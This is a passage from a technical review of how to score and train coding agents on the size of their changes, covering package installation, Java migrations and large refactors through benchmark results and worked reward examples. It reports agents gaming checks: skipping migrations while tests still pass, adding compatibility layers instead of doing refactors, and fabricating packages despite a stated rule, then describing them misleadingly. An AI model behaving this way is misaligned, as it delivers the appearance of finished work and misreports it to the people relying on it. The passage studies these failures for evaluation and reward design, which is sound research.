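SABench, Khurdi's tasks and the two benchmarks by Qu and colleagues were used to evaluate agents, but checks on unwanted changes have also been used to train them. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on AppWorld with a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed. If an unwanted change makes a run fail one of ten tests, the run still earns a reward of 0.9 in training but scores 0 in evaluation, where every test must pass.

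Wang and colleagues used a much stricter reward to train Qwen3.8-27B as a tutor that manages course files, exercises and student profiles. In one task, a student asks for an explanation of conditional probability and a handout. The untrained model wrote a good handout but also logged a learning event. That triggered an update to the student's profile, although the student hadn't submitted any work. The reward is:

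reward = (1 − violation) × (0.35 × effects + 0.35 × order + 0.30 × quality)

The violation term is 1 if the agent makes any forbidden change and 0 otherwise. The other three terms run from 0 to 1 and measure whether the agent made the required changes, worked in the right order and taught well. An attempt with one forbidden profile update scores 0 even if the lesson is perfect. If the agent makes no forbidden changes and gets 0.5 on each of the other three terms, the attempt scores 0.5.

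The model was trained with GRPO on 1,000 tasks, with eight attempts per group, and tested on 60 others. A run counted as a strict success only if the teaching was good, every required check passed and the agent made no forbidden change. The strict success rate, weighted by type of task, rose from 51.47% to 80.74%. Runs that failed a required check on the saved data fell from 63 to 1 out of 180, so the model hadn't simply learned to change nothing.

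The trained model was better at leaving the student's profile alone than at changing it selectively. On explanation tasks, where it should leave the profile alone, strict successes rose from 13 of 30 to 30 of 30. On diagnostic feedback, where it should change only what the student's work justifies, it succeeded in only 12 of 30. The test tasks came from the same 11 categories as the training tasks and used the same tools, so the results don't show whether the model would behave the same way with other software. Because the reward also covered order and teaching quality, the whole improvement can't be attributed to the list of forbidden changes.

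Khurdi's results suggest that this kind of reward could often give a model something to learn from. No model in that study caused damage on every run of any task. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of the approval task. At that rate, a group of eight runs would include at least one damaging run 74% of the time, almost always alongside clean runs that GRPO can reinforce.

However, setting the whole reward to zero makes errors in the list more harmful. If the list forbids a change that the task needs, every complete attempt earns 0. An attempt that does nothing can earn more, because the order score gives some credit for finishing normally within the time limit. Training would then favor inaction, as it can when a numerical estimate is too low. A designer who isn't sure that the list is complete could give zero only for clearly destructive changes, such as deleting records outside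 the task, and subtract a small amount for each of the other unlisted changes.

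## Software installation and environment setup

Most programs rely on packages, which are bundles of code published by other people, and those packages rely on others. When an agent runs one install command, a package manager such as Python's pip works out the full set, downloads it and unpacks it. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites a measurement across ten package ecosystems in which a declared package brought in a median of 8 to 10 indirect ones. A command that requests four packages can easily install 34, and if each contains 60 files, that adds about 2,000 files to the machine. If the project needs the four packages, none of these files are waste.

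The same install command may add far less on one machine than on another, because the package manager skips any suitable package already in the target environment. The necessary footprint of an installation therefore depends on the starting environment as well as the project.

### Direct packages, indirect packages and the rest of the machine

A single total hides differences that matter for a penalty, so it helps to count three things separately:

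- direct packages, which the agent or the project's configuration requests by name
- indirect packages, which the direct packages pull in
- changes outside the project's own environment, such as system libraries, shared packages and background services

An agent controls the number of indirect packages mainly through its choice of direct ones. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) divides the number of packages installed by the number the agent listed to measure the gap between them. If an agent lists 4 direct packages that require 30 indirect ones, the ratio is 34/4, or 8.5.

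A Python project's own environment is usually a virtual environment, a folder with its own set of packages. *HARBOR* (2026), a framework for agents that train robots, creates this folder, then tests that it exists and that the project's package imports without errors. An agent that instead installs packages into the system's shared Python may replace a package version that another program relies on.

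Some outside changes are necessary, though. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Rust build that failed because the machine lacked a system library. Installing `libgcc` with the operating system's package manager fixed the build.

### What setup benchmarks check

*SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tests agents on 93 tasks that start from a bare Linux sandbox. Agents have to install packages, resolve version conflicts, initialize databases or configure background services. Each task in the benchmark's repository, *Setup Bench*, has a starting image (a saved copy of a machine's files), a problem statement and a one-line command that checks for success after the agent finishes.

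Arora and colleagues tested the coding agent OpenHands, which succeeded on 38.9% to 57.4% of tasks that involved setting up a repository and 20.0% to 53.3% of those that involved configuring a local database. They also found that 38% to 89% of its actions were unnecessary "compared to optimal human behavior", which means it took about 1.6 to 9 times as many actions as it needed.

This range measures actions, not their effects. Reading the same file six times is wasteful but installs nothing, while one needless command can install 50 packages. The range may also include exploratory steps that an agent needs but an expert would skip.

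One failure that Arora and colleagues report is that the agent made changes that didn't persist, so a person who took over the environment later couldn't rely on them. A footprint penalty could make this failure more common. For example, an agent can add a tool to the search path for its current session only, or write the setting to a startup file. Only writing to the startup file leaves a lasting change outside the project, so a penalty on such changes would favor the session-only setting.

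Later benchmarks mostly test whether the environment works. *EvoConfig* (2026) counts a setup as successful if the image builds and the project's tests can run, whether or not they pass. Chen and colleagues use a language model to judge whether the test run completed, and their agent succeeded on 75% of 112 projects in nine programming languages. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (2025) measures the average size of the finished images, but reports it separately from its main score, which is based on tests that fail before setup and pass afterwards.

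*RAT* (2026) defines the task as building any environment in which the project's verification commands run without error. Under that definition, an environment with 34 packages and one with 300 are equally good solutions if the commands run in both.

### A training reward with no charge for packages

*PIPer* (Kovrigin, Eliseeva et al., 2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, to write setup scripts for Python projects. The projects came from *EnvBench* (2025), where the best method originally configured 6.69% of the 329 Python repositories. A script succeeds if it finishes without an error code and the program Pyright then finds no unresolved imports, which are places where the code loads a missing package.

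Training had two stages. First, the model learned to imitate 2,500 scripts by a larger model that had run without an error code. Then came reinforcement learning with this reward:

- if the response contains no script: −1
- if the script ends with an error code: 0
- otherwise: max(1 − unresolved imports / 100, 0)

To avoid running thousands of containers, Kovrigin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 predict the error code and the number of unresolved imports. A script with 12 unresolved imports scores 0.88. A script that resolves all of them scores 1, even if it also installs 200 unused packages.

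Neither stage includes a penalty for packages, files or steps. According to the prompt, the model's script will run as root, with full control of the machine, and the model should install any required system packages. The only pressure against extra packages is indirect, since each one adds some risk of a version conflict that makes the script fail.

The training raised the average number of correctly configured repositories from 2.6 to 19 out of 329, about as many as GPT-4o configured. On Repo2Run, a separate set of 420 repositories, the model solved 103 within five attempts, up from 32. But on Terminal-Bench's multi-turn tasks, it solved 4 of 80 within ten attempts, down from 8.

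Penalizing package installation might have made these results worse, because the scripts often installed too little. Kovrigin and colleagues examined GPT-4o's scripts for 40 repositories, of which it had set up only two correctly. In ten repositories, the scripts didn't install packages that the code used but the configuration files didn't list. In nine, they left out an optional group of development packages, such as test tools. Kovrigin and colleagues were looking for causes of failure, so they wouldn't have noticed harmless extra packages.

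Given the reward formula, a low estimate could add to the problem. Suppose a designer subtracted 0.01 from the reward for each package above the estimate. Once the script had reached the estimate, installing a package that brings in nine others would lower the reward by 0.10. If that package resolved a single import, it would add only 0.01, so the model would get a higher reward by leaving the import broken.

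Good estimates would also have been hard to get. Kovrigin and colleagues note that *EnvBench* includes only a few expert-written scripts, so most tasks have no human reference. Even after training, the model produced a fully successful script within five attempts for only 27 of the 329 repositories, which left the other 302 with no successful attempts from which to take a minimum.

*unix-ctf* (2026) trains agents to find hidden strings on Unix machines. By default, an agent earns 15 points for each technique it solves and loses one point per turn. This penalty discourages long searches, but it would be the same for a turn that installs 300 packages as for a turn that reads one file. Like any flat penalty, it also favors giving up early when every attempt in a group fails.

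### One installation under four estimates

Suppose the invoicing program needs 4 direct and 30 indirect packages. One direct package creates PDF invoices, and 12 of the indirect packages are there only to support it. The machine's shared Python already contains 10 of the 30 indirect packages, two of them in versions that are too old. Three attempts pass the tests:

- The clean install puts all 34 packages in a new virtual environment.
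- The system-wide install uses the shared Python. It adds 24 packages and replaces the two old ones, for 26 changes, and another program may have needed the old versions.
- The attempt without PDF export installs 21 packages in a virtual environment and edits one source file so that the program skips the missing feature. It passes because no test creates a PDF.

The table shows the penalty under each estimate, at 0.01 per excess package. The list of permitted changes allows published packages in the project's environment and the installer's download cache, and the penalty is 0.01 for each other package or file changed. The penalties are calculated from invented numbers, not measured in an experiment.

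| Estimate | Clean install | System-wide install | Without PDF export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference, 34 packages | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest successful attempt, 21 packages | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Budget of 40 packages | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget of 10 packages | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| List of permitted changes | 0 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

The human reference is exactly right but has no effect, because both bad attempts change fewer packages than the good one. The budget of 40 also has no effect. It allows nine indirect packages for each direct one, in line with the median above.

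Using the smallest successful attempt as the estimate gives the worst result. The clean install gets a reward of 0.87, while the other two attempts get 0.95 and 1.00. The average is 0.94, so only the clean install has a negative advantage. A budget of 10 ranks the attempts in the same order. The system-wide install gets a lower charge than the clean one because it reuses packages that other programs had already installed, which is also why it can break those programs.

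Only the list of permitted changes gives the system-wide install a larger penalty than the clean one. It barely penalizes the attempt without PDF export, and it wouldn't penalize it at all if PDF support were an optional package group that the agent could leave out without editing code. A test that creates a PDF invoice would catch the omission more directly, since the attempt would then fail.

With that test, the smallest successful attempt would be the system-wide install, and the clean install would still lose 0.08. If attempts with forbidden changes also counted as failures, only the clean install would remain and the estimate would be 34. Checking the feature first, then checking for forbidden changes, and only then comparing sizes gives the right answer here. None of the setup studies above tested that order.

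*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes setup agents that went further than leaving out a package they couldn't install and wrote their own replacement for it. In two of its logs, the agents mentioned the rule against this and then did it anyway. One of them wrote that it should report the environment as impossible to configure, then described its replacement as "providing the missing dependency".

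A fabricated package adds almost nothing to a package count. A list that allows any change inside the project's environment would also allow a fabricated package there, so the list in the example allows only published packages. A checker could enforce this by comparing each installed package with the published version.

Instructions can also remove some of an agent's motive to make unnecessary changes so that tests pass. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) uses an installer prompt that counts a run with 4 failed tests and 128 passed as a complete success, because the agent's job is only to make the tests run. The prompt also forbids editing source files, or downgrading or pinning packages to make a test pass. A designer could also score attempts against these limits.

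### Counting only the direct packages

One simple fix is to count only the packages requested directly. In the example, this gives 4 for both the clean and system-wide installs and 3 for the attempt without PDF export. The count no longer depends on what the machine already contains, and a human reference of 4 would be easy to get from the project's configuration.

But this measure treats the clean and system-wide installs as identical, and it still favors leaving out the PDF package if the estimate comes from the smallest successful solution. It also counts one package that pulls in 200 others as a smaller footprint than two small packages. The configuration files aren't always complete, either. In the ten repositories where GPT-4o missed unlisted packages, an estimate based on those files would have penalized an agent for installing packages the code needed.

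### Starting every attempt from the same image

Training systems already install dependencies in advance. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which trains coding agents, starts every attempt in a fresh, isolated sandbox. If a task has no ready-made image, it builds one with pinned dependencies (exact package versions) and the packages that the tests need. It does this to make rewards more reliable, since they no longer depend on the state of the network.

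A shared image makes the footprint penalties of attempts in a group comparable, but any reference has to come from the same image too. If the reference is recorded in a project environment that already contains the 30 indirect packages, the estimate is only 4 packages. The clean install on a bare image would then receive a penalty of 0.30 for the other 30.

*Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) suggests a way to handle different starting points. Its method, Graph2Env, records what a repository requires and which requirements the environment already meets. The unmet requirements could give an estimate for any machine, though the method uses the record to guide setup, not to set a penalty.

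The main harm of a system-wide install is that replacing a shared package can break other programs. A fresh image also has no other programs to break, so an agent has no reason to learn to avoid such installs. A designer could add a second program that relies on the old versions and test it after each attempt. That would penalize the damage itself and still allow harmless system changes such as installing `libgcc`. This proposal is untested, and it would catch only damage to the programs the designer included.

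### Removing packages one at a time

Delta debugging, which shrinks a patch by deleting pieces and rerunning the tests, could also shrink an installation. Suppose another attempt makes the clean install but adds a charting package with 11 dependencies, for a total of 46 packages. If the program still works without those 12 packages, the estimate falls to 34 and the attempt has an excess of 12.

It makes sense to remove direct packages first, along with any indirect ones that nothing else needs. Removing indirect packages on their own can leave an installation that passes the tests today but lacks dependencies that the package manager lists as required.

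As with patches, the accuracy of the result depends on the check. If no test creates a PDF, the procedure removes the PDF package and its 12 indirect packages. The estimate falls to 21, and the clean install again loses 0.13. The procedure would also remove a code formatter that the program never loads but its developers use every day. Arora and colleagues list incomplete development tools among the agent's regular failures, so this error would penalize agents for installing tools they already install too rarely.

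*Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) points out that static analysis, which reads code without running it, misses packages that a program chooses or loads only while running. Kovrigin and colleagues found such imports in 5 of their 40 repositories. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* therefore runs agent-written programs, traces which packages they use, and treats the rest as bloat. Tracing needs one run instead of one for each removal, but if that run never created a PDF invoice, the PDF package would still look unnecessary.

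## Migrations and refactors that must change many files

In a large migration or refactor, the agent has to work out and make the changes itself, whereas an installer can add thousands of files with one command. A *migration* moves code to a new version, language, framework or platform, for example from Java 8 to Java 17. A *refactor* reorganizes code without changing what it does, for example by renaming an interface or moving duplicated code into one module.

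Migrations and refactors can be far larger than bug fixes. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 refactors from open-source projects. The developers changed an average of 91.5 files and 2,605 lines per refactor, compared with 1.7 files and 33 lines for the gold patches in SWE-bench. One refactor in *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) requires coordinated changes to 244 files of NASA's F Prime flight software.

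In a migration or refactor, a small patch is often a sign of failure. The starting code already passes its tests, so an agent that does nothing also passes, with a footprint of zero. An agent that does nothing on a bug fix fails, because the starting code fails at least one test.

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this problem, with 20 migrations of whole projects, such as rewriting a C library in Rust or replacing the build tool Maven with Gradle. Before the test results count, a language model reads the old and new code and answers questions about whether the old technology is gone. Runs that pass this audit must also pass every fixed test, about 6,500 per task on average. Six coding agents then spend an hour each looking for differences in behaviour that the tests missed.

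The benchmark covered eight frontier models in 26 configurations, with one run of each configuration on every task.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Preserved behaviour by skipping the migration | 30 |
| Migrated but failed at least one fixed test | 252 |
| Migrated and passed the fixed tests, but a checking agent found a difference | 60 |
| Passed all three stages | 28 |
| Neither completed the migration nor preserved behaviour | 150 |

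If success depended only on the fixed tests, 118 runs would have succeeded, including 30 that did not do the migration. A penalty on changed files would probably rank many of those 30 above the runs that did.

### One project with two necessary footprints

*MigrationBench* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) collects 5,102 Java 8 projects that have tests and build with Maven. The main experiments use a harder subset of 300 projects, which average 168 Java files each. The task, which has two versions, is to move a project to Java 17.

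A *minimal* migration has to meet four conditions:

- the project builds and passes its tests under Java 17
- the compiled files are in Java 17 format
- the test methods keep their names
- the number of tests doesn't fall

The last two conditions guard against an easy shortcut, deleting or disabling the tests that break. A *maximal* migration must also upgrade the project's dependencies to their latest major versions. The check uses a list of versions for the 240 most common dependencies as of November 2024.

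The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 300 projects.

| Instructions to the agent | Minimal success | Maximal success | Model calls per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the build and tests pass under Java 17 | 71.7% | 15.3% | 33.7 |
| Also upgrade all dependencies | – | 45.7% | 49.2 |
| Also upgrade, with a tool for looking up versions | – | 53.3% | 59.2 |

The same project therefore has two necessary footprints. Suppose six build files each set the Java version to 8 in one line, and the code otherwise works under Java 17. The minimal migration changes six lines. If upgrading the web framework also renames a package that 80 source files import, the maximal migration changes at least 80 more. Those extra lines are unnecessary if the user asked for the minimal migration but required if they asked for the maximal one.

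Liu and colleagues don't report the size of the agents' patches, but the number of model calls gives a rough idea of the difference in work. The instruction to upgrade dependencies raised the average from 33.7 calls to 49.2, so a budget based on the smaller job would be about 15 calls short for the larger one.

Their checks don't limit excess changes, so an agent that upgrades every dependency without being asked passes the minimal test, just like one that changes six lines. Of the 300 projects, 46 met the maximal conditions even though the agent's instructions didn't mention upgrades. The agent may have upgraded some of these unasked, and others may already have had suitable versions.

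The smallest passing migration also depends heavily on the tests. When Liu and colleagues dropped the test conditions and required only that the code compile in Java 17 format, minimal success rose from 71.7% to 97.7%. Many patches that passed this weaker check had left work undone.

Liu and colleagues have no reference solutions to compare with. *JMigBench* (2026) pairs Java 8 code with human-written Java 11 versions, but only for single functions. These pairs could help estimate the footprint of migrating one function, but not of coordinated changes across a project.

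### Renaming an interface at 140 call sites

Suppose an agent has to rename an interface that 140 other files use, with one call site in each. The counts below leave out the file that defines the interface. Three attempts pass the tests:

- The complete rename changes all 140 files.
- The untidy rename changes the same 140 files and 60 others that don't use the interface.
- The compatibility layer adds one file that makes the old name point to the new one, so all 140 callers keep using the old name.

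The table gives their rewards under the general excess formula, with a weight of 0.01 per file.

| Estimate | Complete rename | Untidy rename | Compatibility layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat limit of 5 files | −0.35 | −0.95 | 1.00 |
| Smallest passing attempt, 1 file | −0.39 | −0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reference of 140 files | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Reference plus 50% slack, 210 files | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
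| Reference plus 5 files of slack, 145 files | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

A hard limit of 5 files would make the task impossible. Using 5 files as the estimate instead gives the complete rename a lower score than doing nothing. Basing the estimate on the smallest passing attempt is no better, because one attempt that takes a shortcut is enough to set the estimate. Using the fewest tool calls has the same problem. Even an estimate from the correct reference doesn't lower the reward for the compatibility layer, because that solution changes too little.

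Thillen and colleagues saw a flat limit cut short a large refactor, though their limit was on cost. Each agent could spend $11 per task, and GPT-5.2 reached that limit on 14 of the 100 tasks even when it had detailed instructions. In another test, GPT-5.2 had to modernize type declarations in a Go project. The developers' own change had replaced one old type name throughout the code. GPT-5.2 ran out of budget partway through, and its patch left the old name in several places.

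A limit on tool calls would create a different problem, because penalizing calls would reward broad search-and-replace commands even where they are dangerous. One such command can change all 140 files, while careful edits might take more than 140 calls. Thillen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied on broad search-and-replace commands and GPT-5.2 on targeted edits. With detailed instructions, Sonnet's patches passed the tests on 43% of tasks and GPT-5.2's on 76%. The models differ in other ways too, so the editing method may not explain the whole gap. Sonnet once used such a command to replace the Go type name correctly across 232 files, but on a large Java refactor its replacements broke the build.

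The choice between proportional and absolute slack matters most on large tasks. In the rename, a slack of 50% permits 70 needless files, far more than an absolute slack of five files. On a two-file fix, the 50% slack is stricter because it permits only one needless file. A designer could apply whichever limit is smaller for each task.

That rule suits a rename, because its necessary files are easy to identify. If the reference is only one of several reasonable designs, valid patches can differ more on a larger job, so slack may need to grow with size. Abdelaziz and colleagues allowed 50% slack on tool calls, and their tests don't show how much a 140-file refactor would need.

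### Checking completeness as well as excess

No footprint estimate can detect the compatibility layer, so it needs a separate check. In the rename, a program can search for the old name and fail any attempt that still uses it. The smallest attempt that passes is then the complete rename, which also gives the right estimate of 140 files. The estimate has to change too, because with a flat estimate of 5, the complete rename would still score −0.35, below the failed compatibility layer's 0.

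Thillen and colleagues generalize this check with rules that search for patterns in code. A reductive rule describes an old pattern that should disappear, and an additive rule describes a new one that should appear. Every reductive rule must match the code only before the developers' refactor, and every additive rule only after it. The average task has about 63 reductive and 18 additive rules. An attempt's alignment score is the share of rules it satisfies if it passes the tests, and zero otherwise.

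The table shows how GPT-5.2 did under different instructions. The line counts exclude documentation, configuration, comments and whitespace.

| Attempt | Lines changed | Passed the tests | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Short hint | 632 | 87% | 7.9% |
| Short hint, with a plan written first | 1,672 | 87% | 15.1% |
| Detailed description | 1,978 | 76% | 69.6% |
| Developers' refactor | 1,954 | 100% | 100% |

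If tests alone determine success, a footprint penalty would push the model towards the top of the table. The best-aligned agent patches were also the largest, and were close in size to the developers' patches.

The short hints averaged 38 characters, so low alignment often means that the agent chose a different refactor from the developers. But some patches were plainly shortcuts. In one task, the developers of Amazon's command-line tool had replaced an external testing package, `mock`, with the version built into Python, rewriting the imports in 178 test files. Given only the hint "Update test mocking dependencies", GPT-5.2 updated two shared files and added a compatibility layer that kept the old import statements working. Its patch left all 178 test files unchanged and satisfied 3.1% of the rules.

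Rules can also penalize a valid solution. On the same task, Sonnet updated 144 of the 178 test files but satisfied only 15.6% of the rules, partly because it imported the built-in package directly instead of through the project's own module. Thillen and colleagues call this penalty a bit harsh. They had used a language model to filter out rules that enforced arbitrary choices, and a human expert agreed with the model's decisions on 24 of 30 sampled rules.

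A patch that passes every rule may still be the wrong size. In a refactor of route names in a web application, the developers changed 51 files. Two agents satisfied every rule, one by changing 43 files and the other by changing 87. The smaller patch could have missed some places and still passed, because a single match satisfies an additive rule. The larger one added route names in files outside the developers' refactor. It would be 31 files over a limit set at 5 files more than the reference, and 11 over a limit set at 50% more.

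Thillen and colleagues measure unrelated changes by calculating *precision*, the share of a patch's changed lines that match a rule. The developers' patches average only 48.5%, because many necessary lines match no rule. Penalizing every unmatched line would therefore penalize more than half of the average reference patch. With detailed instructions, the agents' average precision ranged from 47.3% to 52.8%, which gives no sign that they made more unrelated changes than the developers.

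*RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 Python tasks whose reference solutions change 2 to 31 files. Its tests check the code's structure for the edits each refactor needs. They can show which edit is missing, but an agent can pass them even if it also changes other files.

The tasks in *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) are much smaller. Each of its 1,099 Java tasks specifies one method and the kind of refactor to perform. RefactoringMiner checks that the requested refactor happened and that nothing else about the program's function changed. Of the 554 attempts by DeepSeek-V3 that compiled and passed the tests, 97 failed this check. In a later test, GPT-5.1-Codex succeeded on 82.6% of single refactors but only 39.4% of those that combined two, often because it completed only part of the requested change.

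The same tool can look for refactors that nobody requested. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) uses it to study refactors that coding agents mixed into 4,608 patches for Java issues. This works best when the task names the permitted refactor, because a large job may legitimately combine many kinds of refactor.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) uses a language model to grade each refactor against a list of about 17 criteria. The model checks whether old definitions, helpers and unused imports are gone, which should catch a compatibility layer. It also deducts points if the refactor breaks an interface or causes a regression. Most of the refactoring tasks specify the interface that the new code must provide, so the agent has less to guess.

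*SmellBench* (2026) adds structural flaws to clean code and asks agents to remove them. As with injected faults, the original code provides a working reference. The benchmark also scores whether agents find the right places to change, because most models pass more than 80% of the test cases and the tests alone barely distinguish between them.

These results support checking completeness when evaluating agents, but not any particular training reward. Hong et al., Liu et al., Thillen et al. and Gautam et al. all tested existing models, and none trained a model with a footprint penalty. Thillen et al. note that OpenAI says it trains its models on large refactors but hasn't published how it evaluates them.

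### Computing the affected files from the code

For a rename, a program can find the 140 call sites before the agent starts. The simplest way is to search for the name as text. A language server, which code editors use to jump from a function to the places that use it, is more precise because it can distinguish functions that share a name.

*Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026) compared text search with a language server in a small preliminary study. Claude Opus 4.8 had to list every call to each of five functions in a Python library. When it used text search, 76% of the places it listed were real calls, compared with all of them when it used a language server. With either tool, it found only about two thirds of the real calls.

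The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Xu used the same language server, Pyright, to decide which calls were real. Pyright had by definition found every call on the answer list, so the low share of calls found must mean that the agent dropped some or never queried Pyright for them. A designer should therefore take the estimate directly from the language server's output. If an agent listed only two thirds of the 140 call sites, the estimate would be 93 files, and a complete rename would exceed it by 47.

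The choice of program matters too. Xu first tried a different language server to produce the answer list, but abandoned it because its results were too incomplete. Text search is much less reliable for common names. In a TypeScript project, the agent used text search to list the calls to a function named `parseAccept`, and only 7% of the places it listed were real calls.

A list of calls can still omit places that a rename must change. In another test, Xu had agents rename functions across several files and ran the code to check the result. Agents with text search completed every rename, while those with a basic language server failed three quarters of them by missing a call site. A version of the server that also showed the text of each line closed most of the gap, but not all of it, because a rename must also update comments and strings, which the language server leaves out.

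Combining the two methods would check completeness and limit excess. Suppose the language server finds the 140 calling files, and a text search finds the old name in 25 others, such as documentation and settings files. The agent must change all 140 and may change any of the 25, and any other changed file is excess. This is the same rule as for lists of permitted changes, except that a program writes most of the list. The rule would need no general allowance for extra files, but someone would have to check the 25 files for unrelated uses of the name. None of these studies tested the combination.

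The method is much weaker for other large jobs. Hong and colleagues point out that when a project changes its web framework, the agent must mostly reproduce behaviour that the old framework supplied, such as how it reported errors. A program can list the files that import the framework, but it can't estimate how much new code will replace it.

### Giving each part its own estimate

A designer could split a large job into parts and estimate each separately. The rename might become seven parts of 20 files each. An untidy edit is then easier to trace, and one bad estimate affects only part of the job.

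Some evidence suggests that agents are more likely to finish a task when it is split into smaller parts. Gautam and colleagues took tasks that a GPT-4 agent had solved separately and combined them in threes, and the agent solved none of the combined tasks. In their main tests, no agent solved a task that required changes to more than six files. Giving the agent a running list of its own edits raised the number of solved tasks by an average of 43.9%. These models are old, though, and GPT-5.2's results on refactors that average more than 90 files show that newer models can handle much larger jobs.

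Liu and colleagues tested splitting the maximal migration between a program, which upgraded the dependencies, and an agent, which then repaired whatever broke. This approach had the same 53.3% success rate as an agent that looked up the versions and did everything itself, but it used 11% fewer model calls. They didn't set a separate budget for either part.

A half-finished refactor often doesn't work. If the first part renames the interface and updates 20 of its callers, the other 120 callers break. Gautam and colleagues found that agents ran into trouble when their tools rejected edits that caused errors later edits would have fixed. A designer who requires every part to pass the tests would cause the same trouble.

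When a migration is split into parts, programmers can keep the tests passing throughout by adding a temporary compatibility layer before the first part and deleting it after the last. The layer is a legitimate step, but a penalty applied after each part would treat it as excess unless the estimate allowed for it. The final comparison has to cover the whole job and confirm that the layer is gone.

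Slack also adds up across parts. Allowing five extra files for each of seven parts permits 35 needless files, compared with five for the undivided job. Proportional slack permits 70 whether or not the job is divided. If the agent chooses the split, it can gain more absolute slack by creating more parts, so the designer should fix either the split or the total slack in advance.

### Asking the user which scope is meant

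No program can compute the scope if the request is ambiguous. In the Java experiments, every agent received the same user message, a request to migrate the entire codebase to Java 17. Only the system instructions, and only for some agents, included a request to upgrade the dependencies too. An agent couldn't tell from the user message alone whether the necessary footprint included those upgrades.

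Clearer instructions help. In Gautam and colleagues' tests, the GPT-4 agent solved 12% of tasks with a brief, loosely worded instruction and 27% with one that described the required edits. GPT-5.2 improved much more in Thillen and colleagues' results, from 7.9% alignment with a short hint to 69.6% with a full description. But none of these agents asked the user a question, and the answer to one question gives far less information than a full description.

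Thillen and colleagues ran one test that resembles asking the user to choose from a list of proposals. The agent wrote several plans from the short hint, and a language model that had seen the full description picked the one closest to the developers' refactor. GPT-5.2's alignment rose from 15.1% with a single plan to 20.6% with several. Claude Sonnet 4.5's hardly changed, and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini's fell from 9.8% to 4.2%. Choosing among plans helps only if at least one is close to what the user wants and the agent can carry it out.

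An agent can also ask too many questions. In SABench, the model with the fewest unauthorized writes also asked the most needless questions. An agent should ask only when the possible answers lead to different work, as with the two Java migrations, and shouldn't ask what to call a renamed interface when the request gives the new name.

To train this behaviour, a designer could give a simulated user a hidden preference for the minimal or the maximal migration and set the estimate to match. The user's preference would then determine whether upgrading dependencies counted as excess or as required work, so an agent that always guessed the same scope would sometimes be wrong. The training would also need clear requests, with a small deduction for each question, so that the agent doesn't learn to ask every time.
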